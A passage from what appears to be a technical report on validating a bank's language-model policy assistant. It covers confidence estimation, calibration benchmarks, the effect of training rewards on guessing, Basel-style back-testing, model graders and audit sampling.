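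A probe could give the repeated error a low score if the activations differ when the model is wrong, or if the marked answers include similar mistakes. The probe may still work badly on new material. Damani and colleagues fitted a simple linear probe that had an ECE of 0.10 on questions like those it was fitted to and 0.38 on other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.55 on the familiar questions and 0.53 on the others, barely better than chance. A second language model that they trained to predict correctness did better, with an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on others. A bank that rents its model usually has no access to the activations, so it would need the vendor to run a probe.

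Recalibration also learns from marked answers, but it uses only the raw confidence. Temperature scaling is a simpler form of the logistic correction in the policy assistant's recalibration layer. It fits a single number, $T$, and divides the log-odds by it:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The assistant's layer had $a$ close to zero and $b = 0.68$, so it was nearly the same as temperature scaling with $T = 1.47$. The corrected confidence estimates the share of right answers among marked answers with the same raw confidence. The layer therefore lowers every answer at 95% to 88%, including the repeated error.

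*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* objects that such corrections add calibration from outside to a model that lacks it. That is true, but a bank need not care where calibration comes from as long as the correction still fits the questions officers are asking.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of a single percentage, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. The simplest version works as follows:

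1. The bank collects $n$ questions with known answers. For each question, it gives the correct answer a score that is higher the less the model favours it, such as 1 minus the share of sampled answers with that meaning.
2. It chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the $n$ scores from low to high, and takes the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as its cut-off.
3. For a new question, it scores every candidate answer in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

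The set $C$ then contains the correct answer $y$ with probability

$$P(y \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. Suppose $n$ is 999 and $\alpha$ is 10%, so $k$ is 900. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, although poor confidence estimates make the sets larger. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information. It fails if officers start asking about a new product or the vendor replaces the model.

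If the set contains more than one answer, the assistant can abstain and refer the question to the specialist. But the 90% applies to all questions together, not to the ones the assistant answers. Suppose that, of 1,000 sets, 600 contain a single answer and 100 miss the correct one. If all the misses are among the 600, only 500 of those answers are right, or 83%.

The repeated error could be one of these misses, with a set that contains only "two years". If the model never produces the correct answer to a question, that answer gets the worst possible score of 1. Once this happens for more than about 10% of the bank's test questions, the cut-off also reaches 1, and the guarantee holds only because the set has to allow any answer. Rewording can also make the assistant abstain unnecessarily. If the bank does not group candidates by meaning, the method treats three wordings of one correct answer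 as three competing answers.

| Method | What the figure estimates | Repeated error | Reworded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Chance that the model writes this exact text | High | Too low |
| Stated number | Confidence a writer would attach to such an answer | Probably high | Probably high |
| Agreement in meaning | Chance that the model gives an answer with this meaning | High | High |
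| Probe | Share right among marked answers with similar activations | Possibly low | Probably high |
| Recalibration | Share right among marked answers with the same raw confidence | Same as others in its group | Depends on the raw figure |
| Conformal prediction | Chance that a set contains the correct answer | May be a set of one wrong answer | One answer, if grouped by meaning |

The probe is the only method with a real chance of catching the repeated error from the model's own signals, but the probe that Damani and colleagues tested ranked answers poorly. To find such errors reliably, someone has to compare the answers with the lending manual.

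### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer and a percentage on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times.

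Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Even a model that is right 75% of the time would do worse if it always stated 100% confidence, scoring 0.25.

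A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 82.7%, so their scores have different baselines. If the volunteer had stated 70.5% confidence in every answer, the score would have been 0.208, so varying the confidence halved it. Gemini's varying confidence reduced its score by only 28% from the corresponding baseline of 0.143. This comparison covers one person and one set of questions, but it suggests that matching the volunteer's Brier score is less impressive than it looks.

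Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, and its stated confidence was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers. In the GPT-5 family, the score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the highest.

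All 15 models were released before autumn 2026, and the officers who use the policy assistant do not ask multiple-choice questions. The spread between models is probably the most useful result for a bank. Two models from the same vendor and generation scored 0.103 and 0.367, so a bank cannot infer a model's calibration from its vendor or release date.

### What training does to confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made token probabilities less well calibrated. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts, which show that the pre-trained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions match its accuracy well, but match it less closely after reinforcement learning. Stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even in a base model. The one that Damani and colleagues used had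 an ECE of 0.53 when they asked it to give its confidence as a number.

They then trained this model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways on 20,000 questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. The policy assistant is in a similar situation when its search tool misses the relevant page.

One version of the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also paid a penalty based on the Brier score. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, its reward was

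$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, leaving $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy for calibration. With the Brier penalty alone, it could get a penalty of zero by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

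| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other datasets | AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In the middle row, ECE on the training task fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more questions right. Its error rate is also 0.37 and its AUROC is 0.50, which is what you would see if it stated almost 100% confidence for every answer. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

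The Brier penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved the ranking, unlike the similar training by Wang and colleagues described earlier, perhaps because this model started from a ranking no better than chance. Most of the gain came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number only reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The advantage was smaller with training on mathematics. The new reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers also reached 0.10 and ranked them better.

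These results come from only one small model, and its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still three times the policy assistant's 0.07. The training also counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference text, so correct answers in other words counted as wrong. To some extent, the model was learning the probability of using the expected wording. A bank that rents its model cannot apply this training itself and has to depend on the vendor.

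### Long answers and tasks with many steps

Most of these tests use short answers that are either right or wrong. If the policy assistant writes ten statements about a loan application, "95% confident" could mean that each statement is 95% likely to be right or that all ten are. If each is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If the errors always occur together, it is 95%. The bank has to decide which probability it wants before anyone can check whether the stated confidence is accurate.

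A model can decline to answer a question and still give false information. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist and examined 64 of the responses that declined to answer. Of these, 23 still made specific factual claims about related topics, and 11 contained false or invented information. A system that treated all abstentions as safe would have passed on these errors.

An agent's confidence in a whole task raises a similar difficulty. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 67%, assuming failures are independent. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, so estimating its chance of success requires observing the outcomes of whole tasks, not just individual steps.

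Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in research mathematics that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities distinguished the conjectures it resolved from those it did not with an AUROC of 0.714. This is a respectable result for problems nobody had solved, especially since the model had already excluded those it thought it was unlikely to resolve. It supports using the probabilities to choose which problems to try first, but does not show whether they were well calibrated.

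### Guessing and abstaining

The most widely reported figures on how models handle uncertainty come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The company's "hallucination rate" is

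$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly. Results from the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are not comparable with earlier results because the company removed questions that had become too easy.

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, it was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

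These figures measure how willing a model is to abstain, but not its calibration, because the test never collects a confidence estimate. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might face 1,000 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 500 of them and a 30% chance on the rest. If it answers everything, it gets 600 right and 400 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it answers only the first 500 and abstains on the rest, it gets 450 right and 50 wrong, and its rate is 9%. Its knowledge and calibration are the same in both cases. Another model could give the same 500 answers but claim to be 100% sure of each. It would be overconfident by ten percentage points and still have a rate of 9%.

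In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. But Gemma gave false descriptions 59% of the time and Llama 30%, mostly because Llama abstained far more often.

A low hallucination rate can also come with fewer right answers. Based on the published scores, and ignoring partially correct answers, Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 653 right and 173 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 580 right and 46 wrong. A bank that expects officers to act on the answers would probably prefer Gemini's record, while one whose specialists check everything might prefer Claude's. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so a bank can't decide from the hallucination rate alone.

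### Do tests reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a two-part explanation for why models guess. Their paper is about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

The first is that pre-training produces some errors even if its data contain none. Birthdays are an example, because no pattern lets a model work out one person's birthday from another's. The researchers prove a lower bound on the error rate that depends on the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination is still avoidable, because a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know", but it would no longer match the distribution of its training text.

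*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines truth only by what the source documents contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it correctly stated a bank's unpublished lending rule. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing possible outputs into valid ones and errors.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores zero, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way. Developers who optimise their models for these tests during post-training may therefore be training them to guess instead of admitting uncertainty.

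They propose stating a confidence target, $t$, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. At the policy assistant's threshold of 70%, it would cost about 2.3. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt such penalties, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence on developers.

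The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove that test scores caused current models to be overconfident. Damani and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained the same model with two different rewards, and only the one that penalised misplaced confidence produced useful confidence estimates. This supports the view that rewards matter, although the experiment tested a training reward and not the effect of a public leaderboard.

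Penalties for wrong answers can also make models too cautious. Jackson and colleagues accept the argument and subtract a point for each wrong answer, but they acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they first tested. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Users may also prefer an assistant that attempts an answer, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep models guessing regardless of how tests are scored.

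Some benchmark scoring has changed since 2025. Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its main index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on the hallucination rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest raises its expected score by guessing on one more question only if the guess has a more than 50% chance of being right.

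The rate has not fallen steadily from one model to the next. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra lowered the rate from 92% to 51% with only a modest gain in accuracy, so most of the change came from abstaining more. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's on the new version. A bank that upgraded from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra might get more correct answers, but it would have to recheck how often the assistant guesses.

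## Comparing stated confidence with outcomes

To find out whether a 90% confidence estimate is reliable, a bank has to check how often answers given at 90% were right. Banks have done this outcomes analysis for decades by back-testing their forecasts of trading losses and defaults. The arithmetic needs little change for the policy assistant, but it is harder to establish which answers were right.

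### Counting exceptions

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) added back-testing to the capital rules for trading. An exception is a day when the trading loss exceeds the 99% value at risk. A correct model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, though the count varies by chance from year to year. The Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the number of exceptions into three zones.

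| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | None |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | Higher capital requirement |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Higher capital requirement, or a ban on using the model |

The amber zone exists because no single cut-off works well. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a correct model has a 10.8% chance each year of producing five or more exceptions and leaving the green zone. A model whose value at risk covers only 97% of days has a 12.8% chance of staying in the green zone. Moving the cut-off to seven exceptions would reduce false alarms to 1.4%, but the model with 97% coverage would then pass 37.5% of the time. Before acting on an amber result, the supervisor should therefore encourage the bank to present more information about the model.

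The same rule can produce zones for the policy assistant. The amber zone starts at the smallest number of wrong answers for which a well-calibrated assistant has at least a 95% chance of giving that many or fewer. The red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 250 answers given at 90% confidence, up to 32 wrong answers would be green, 33 to 43 amber, and 44 or more red. A well-calibrated assistant would leave the green zone about 6% of the time. An assistant that was right only 85% of the time would stay in the green zone about 19% of the time.

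### From rating grades to confidence buckets

For default models, the bank compares the number of defaults in a grade with the number it predicted. Suppose a grade has $n$ borrowers with a predicted default probability of $p$, and $k$ of them default. If the prediction is right and the borrowers default independently of each other, $k$ follows a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$. In a large grade, the bank can use the approximation

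$$z = \frac{k - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

If the bank predicts a 2% chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, it expects 20 defaults, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If 25 borrowers default, $z$ is 1.1, which is below the usual 5% cut-off of 1.64, so the bank does not reject the 2% estimate. If 30 default, $z$ is 2.3, and the bank rejects it. Supervisors mostly test for too many defaults, because a bank that underestimates defaults holds too little capital.

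*Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks between 2017 and 2024. The test rejected 301 of 2,250 yearly grade results, covering 16.7% of the lending. One rejected grade had 9,493 borrowers and about €29 billion of exposure. Its predicted default rate was 1.54% and its observed rate was 1.75%. A prediction of 1.58% would have passed. With so many borrowers, the test can detect a gap that hardly matters, so a validator also has to consider the gap's size and cost.

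To apply the test to the policy assistant, the bank uses confidence buckets as grades. Suppose the assistant has given 400 answers at 90% confidence, and 340 of them (85%) were right. The bank expected 360, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 6$, so

$$z = \frac{340 - 360}{6} \approx -3.3.$$

A well-calibrated assistant would perform this poorly in only about one batch in a thousand, so the bank rejects the calibration. The gap is also large enough to matter, because officers received 60 wrong answers instead of the expected 40.

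### Errors that come in clusters

This calculation treats the 400 answers as independent, but loan officers tend to ask about the same things. If the assistant misreads the passage on self-employed applicants, it may get every question about that passage wrong. Suppose the 400 questions concern only 20 passages, with 20 questions about each, and that any two answers about the same passage have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3 in whether they are right. With $m$ questions per passage, each answer is correlated with $m-1$ others, which multiplies the variance of the total by the design effect:

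$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7.$$

Dividing 400 by 6.7 gives an effective sample size of about 60. The standard error of the share of correct answers rises from 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points, and $z$ moves from −3.3 to −1.3. The bank can no longer reject the stated 90% confidence, but it hasn't confirmed that figure either, because a 95% confidence interval around the observed 85% now runs from about 76% to 94%.

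The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a bank would have to estimate the real value from its own marked answers. It could also calculate the accuracy for each passage and see how much the 20 figures vary. Marking more answers about the same passages would help very little. With 100 questions on each of the 20 passages, the bank would mark 2,000 answers and still have an effective sample of only 65. One question on each of 400 passages would give it an effective sample of close to 400.

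Borrowers also default together, because a recession hurts many of them in the same year. The Basel Committee studies of rating systems calculated how many defaults among 1,000 borrowers should lead a bank to reject a predicted default rate of 5% at 99% confidence. The threshold is 68 if borrowers default independently and 252 if the values of their assets have a correlation of 20%. Even an asset correlation of 5%, which implies a default correlation of only 1.2%, raises the threshold from 68 to 128. At that default correlation, the design-effect formula implies that 1,000 borrowers provide about as much evidence as 77 independent ones, and 10,000 provide about as much as 83.

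In simulations by Casellina and colleagues with a default probability of 5% and an asset correlation of 5%, the ordinary test rejected correct models 22% to 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and it did worst in the largest portfolios. When they corrected the test for correlation between borrowers and for the tendency of bad years to follow each other, the share of lending in rejected grades fell from 16.7% to about 3%. They took the correlations from earlier research because eight years of data were too few to estimate them, so whether most of the apparent miscalibration is real depends on an assumption they could not test with their data.

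A lender can't do much about this, since all its borrowers live through the same economy and each year adds only one year of evidence. The bank with the policy assistant can draw questions from more passages, which helps as long as the errors on different passages are unrelated. A fault in the search tool or a change to the vendor's model would affect every passage at once, as a recession affects every borrower. For default models, the Basel Committee studies suggest treating a rejection by the simple test as an early warning that calls for a closer look at the rating system. It seems sensible to treat the −3.3 the same way.

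### Grading the answers

A bank can see a default in its own records, but it finds a wrong answer only when someone compares the answer with the lending manual. A bank that handles 100,000 questions a year will be tempted to use a second language model for these comparisons.

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. It can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. If $\theta$ is the true share of right answers, $q_1$ the chance that the grader passes a right answer and $q_0$ the chance that it fails a wrong one, the share it passes is

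$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the grader passes 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Of the 400 answers at 90% confidence, it passes 333 of the 340 right ones and 30 of the 60 wrong ones, for a total of 363, or 91%. The bank then calculates a $z$ of +0.5 and concludes that the assistant is, if anything, slightly underconfident.

A strict grader causes the opposite error. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, compared a model grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters who had the official answers. The grader failed 15% of the answers that the humans accepted, often because they were correct but not specific enough, and passed only 3% of those the humans rejected. With such a grader, answers given with a perfectly calibrated 90% confidence would appear correct only 77% of the time, and the bank would adjust confidence levels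 that were already accurate.

The rule for what counts as correct can matter as much as the grader. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports 81% accuracy on a set of test questions when an answer could match any of several reference answers, and 74% when it had to match a single one. The confidence scores came from a component trained on single-reference grades, and its calibration error roughly halved, to 0.03, when the test answers were graded the same way, so much of the apparent miscalibration came from the marking. Trading desks have a similar problem, because fees and trades made during the day can distort the daily result. The Basel rules require banks to count exceptions using both the actual result and a hypothetical one that holds the previous day's positions fixed, and to use the higher count. A bank could likewise mark its assistant's answers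 under a strict and a lenient rule and report both results.

If the bank knows the grader's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.908 − 0.5) / 0.48 = 0.85, which is the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction needs good estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$, but wrong answers are scarce. If a specialist marks 100 answers and 15 are wrong, the estimated share of wrong answers that the grader passes has a standard error of 13 percentage points. That alone gives the corrected accuracy a standard error of about 4 points, nearly as large as the 5-point gap the bank wants to detect.

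The grader's error rates may also differ between groups of answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying a correction measured on one model to another can badly bias the result, and can even rank two models in the wrong order. The bias is worst when the denominator, here 0.48, is small. A bank could make the same mistake by using one correction for all its confidence buckets. Wrong answers given at 95% may be more plausible than wrong answers given at 60%, so the grader may be more likely to mark them correct. A single correction would then overstate the assistant's accuracy on the high-confidence answers, which officers trust most.

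### How accurate model graders are

Recent model graders agree closely with people when marking short factual answers against a reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people marked 400 short answers, half of which the model grader had passed and half failed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 between the grader and one person, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a grader and a person gave the same verdict on 98% to 100% of factual answers.

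High agreement between a grader and a specialist can hide how often the grader passes wrong answers, the error that matters most here, because agreement depends mainly on the right answers. If 85% of answers are right, a grader that passed everything would agree with the specialist 85% of the time. A bank should therefore ask for the pass rate on wrong answers. The sample of 400 is more persuasive than a raw agreement percentage because it was evenly split. Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses, but both could have been wrong about the same ones.

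Results are more mixed for long answers. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested 171 combinations of model and instructions on 570 students' computer vision exams, each of which two people had also marked. The best combination had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two people differed by 2.61. A bank choosing one combination in advance could expect a larger error than the best of the 171. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's marks differed substantially from those of human examiners on a Polish legal exam that included writing a judgment.

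The policy assistant's answers fall between these cases. Many are as short as "two years", and the manual contains the correct answer, but nobody has recorded it as the reference answer to the officer's question. A grader has to find the right passage first, and it may fail in the same way as the assistant. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers, and warns that grading errors can lead a user to choose the worse of two methods for estimating confidence.

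### Graders that share the assistant's mistakes

A grader may make the same errors as a bank's assistant even when it comes from a different vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

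The random baseline makes the result look a little stronger than it is. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people who independently got a question wrong would also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time. For grading, however, the reason for the agreement hardly matters. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because the key marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the scores of more accurate models. If a grader also gets wrong 80% of the questions the assistant gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it passes 48% of the assistant's errors. The 50% in the example above is therefore plausible for a grader that relies on its own knowledge, but pessimistic for one with a reliable reference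 answer.

Adding more graders helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The design-effect formula applies to judges as well as to questions about the same passage, and it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models, judging which of two responses was better, were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. A unanimous panel can still help a bank decide which answers a person should review first, but a bank that treated ten votes as ten independent opinions would be much too confident in the verdict.

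### What bank validators propose

Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, set out a validation method for systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents, as the policy assistant does. The team came from Wells Fargo, the software company H2O.ai and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. They distrust language models as graders, both because a grader may share the misconceptions of the model it assesses and because a bank would struggle to explain its verdicts to a supervisor. Their method has four steps:

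1. Software sorts the passages in the documents into topics and draws a sample from every topic. A language model then writes test questions from the sampled passages.
2. The validator scores each answer with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. To measure groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved passages support the answer, software finds the most similar retrieved sentence for each sentence of the answer and averages the similarities.
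3. People mark a sample of answers, and a logistic regression turns the scores into the probability that a person would accept the answer.
4. Conformal prediction, fitted on a second marked sample, labels each answer as acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain. Uncertain answers need further review.

The first step deals with part of the clustering problem by spreading the questions across the manual. The validator also knows which passage each question came from and can grade the answer against it. However, these are not the questions officers ask, so the measured accuracy may differ from the accuracy in use.

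The second step looks weaker for lending rules. "The bank requires two years of accounts" and "The bank requires three years of accounts" differ by one word, and a similarity score may barely distinguish them. Sudjianto and colleagues offer an alternative that should do better, a model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. Neither method would catch a retrieval error. If the search tool retrieves the rule for the wrong type of borrower, the answer can be fully supported by that rule and still be wrong, so the validator should also compare the answer with the passage the question was based on.

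Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the method with example charts but do not report how often its verdicts were wrong. The proposal is well developed, but a bank has no error rate to compare with the figures for model graders. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which also concerns financial uses, accepts model graders as long as they follow a detailed scoring guide. For high-risk uses, it recommends calibrating them against cases that people have rated and having experts recheck them periodically. Both approaches need a regular supply of answers marked by people.

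### The answers nobody checks

In daily use, the specialist marks only the answers below the 70% threshold, which in the earlier example are the 100 given at 60%. The specialist finds 56 of them right, so the bank learns that its assistant is slightly overconfident at 60%. It learns nothing about the other 900 answers, which contain 156 errors. Collecting these records for ten years would not help, because they would never include an answer given at 95%.

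Complaints from officers are a poor measure of accuracy. If officers report only 20 of the 156 errors and the bank counts every other answer as right, the 900 answers appear to be 98% accurate, when the true figure is 83%.

Lending data has a similar gap. A bank sees whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have, so a default model fitted to approved loans may be wrong about the kind of applicant the bank usually rejects. The bank does observe outcomes where it has put money at risk, whereas the policy assistant's untested answers are the ones that officers act on. To fill the gap in its lending data, the bank would have to make loans it expects to lose money on. The assistant's gap is much easier to fill, because the bank already has the 900 answers and only has to mark some of them.

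The remedy is a random audit, in which the bank samples from all the answers that went straight to officers and the specialist marks them without seeing the stated confidence. The sample has to be random because choosing answers that looked suspicious would overstate the error rate. Some answers will be hard to grade, and leaving those out could make the assistant look better than it is. The Basel rules for trading models treat missing outcomes strictly, counting any day without a usable result as an exception. A bank could do the same with audited answers that the specialist cannot settle.

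When the bank combines the audit with its routine checks, it has to give more weight to answers that were less likely to be selected. Suppose it audits one in 20 of the 900 answers and finds 37 of the 45 right. Each audited answer stands for 20, so the bank estimates that 740 of the 900 are right. Adding the 56 right answers from the specialist's routine work gives an accuracy of about 80%. Pooling the marked answers without weighting them would give 93 out of 145, or 64%, because the routine checks concentrate on the least reliable answers.

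An audit of 45 answers is too small to test calibration because its standard error is nearly six percentage points. With about 250 independent answers from the 90% bucket, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting that the bucket's true accuracy was 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At ten minutes per answer, a specialist would need about 42 hours to check them. If the questions came in clusters of 20 with a within-cluster correlation of 0.3, the bank would need nearly 1,700 answers and 280 hours, so limiting the number of audited questions about any one passage would save time.

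The same marks can show whether a model grader is good enough to take over some of the work. If 85% of answers are correct, 250 audited answers would include about 37 wrong ones. That is enough to distinguish a grader that passes 50% of wrong answers from one that passes 10%, but not from one that passes 40%.

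## Intended use and the generality of language models

An audit of 250 answers tests the policy assistant on the questions that officers happened to ask during the audit. The result holds for next year's questions only if they are similar. Banks deal with this in older models by tying each validation to an intended use, meaning the decisions, users and kinds of input the bank has approved the model for. This is harder with a language model because it responds to almost any question.

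### Why validation depends on the use

In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. They say model development usually starts with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data and tests. If a bank wants to use a model for a new purpose, the agencies consider it sound practice to analyse the new use and review the existing controls.

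A model that predicts loan defaults shows why. Suppose 90% of the borrowers in a grade are salaried and default at 1%, while the other 10% are self-employed and default at 4%. The grade's default rate is 1.3%, and a bank that predicts 1.3% should pass its back-tests. If the bank then markets its loans to the self-employed until they make up half the grade, the rate rises to 2.5%. The formula is the same and neither group has become riskier, but the prediction is now much too low.

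The guidance excludes generative AI, but the OCC examiner framework also starts with a system's purpose. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is and isn't for, who or what may invoke it, which data it may use, which actions it may take, and when a person has to step in. Such a document can quickly become outdated because banks keep deploying these systems in "new use cases not previously contemplated" (OCC, 2026).

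### The argument from generality

Some practitioners think that language models are too general for this approach. Their argument has three premises:

1. A calibration figure is an average over a population of questions.
2. To rely on the figure, a validator has to know that population and know that the questions in use resemble it.
3. A general model has no fixed population of questions.

If all three are true, no calibration figure for the model as a whole can support its use. Stanley similarly argues that people can apply these tools to problems the developers never anticipated, so what counts as appropriate use keeps changing and full validation before deployment is nearly impossible.

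The first premise follows from the definition of calibration, which is an average over a population of questions. This would do no harm if a model were equally well calibrated on every kind of question, because the average would then be the same for any population. The policy assistant illustrates the problem that arises when calibration differs between kinds of question.

### A change in the mix of questions

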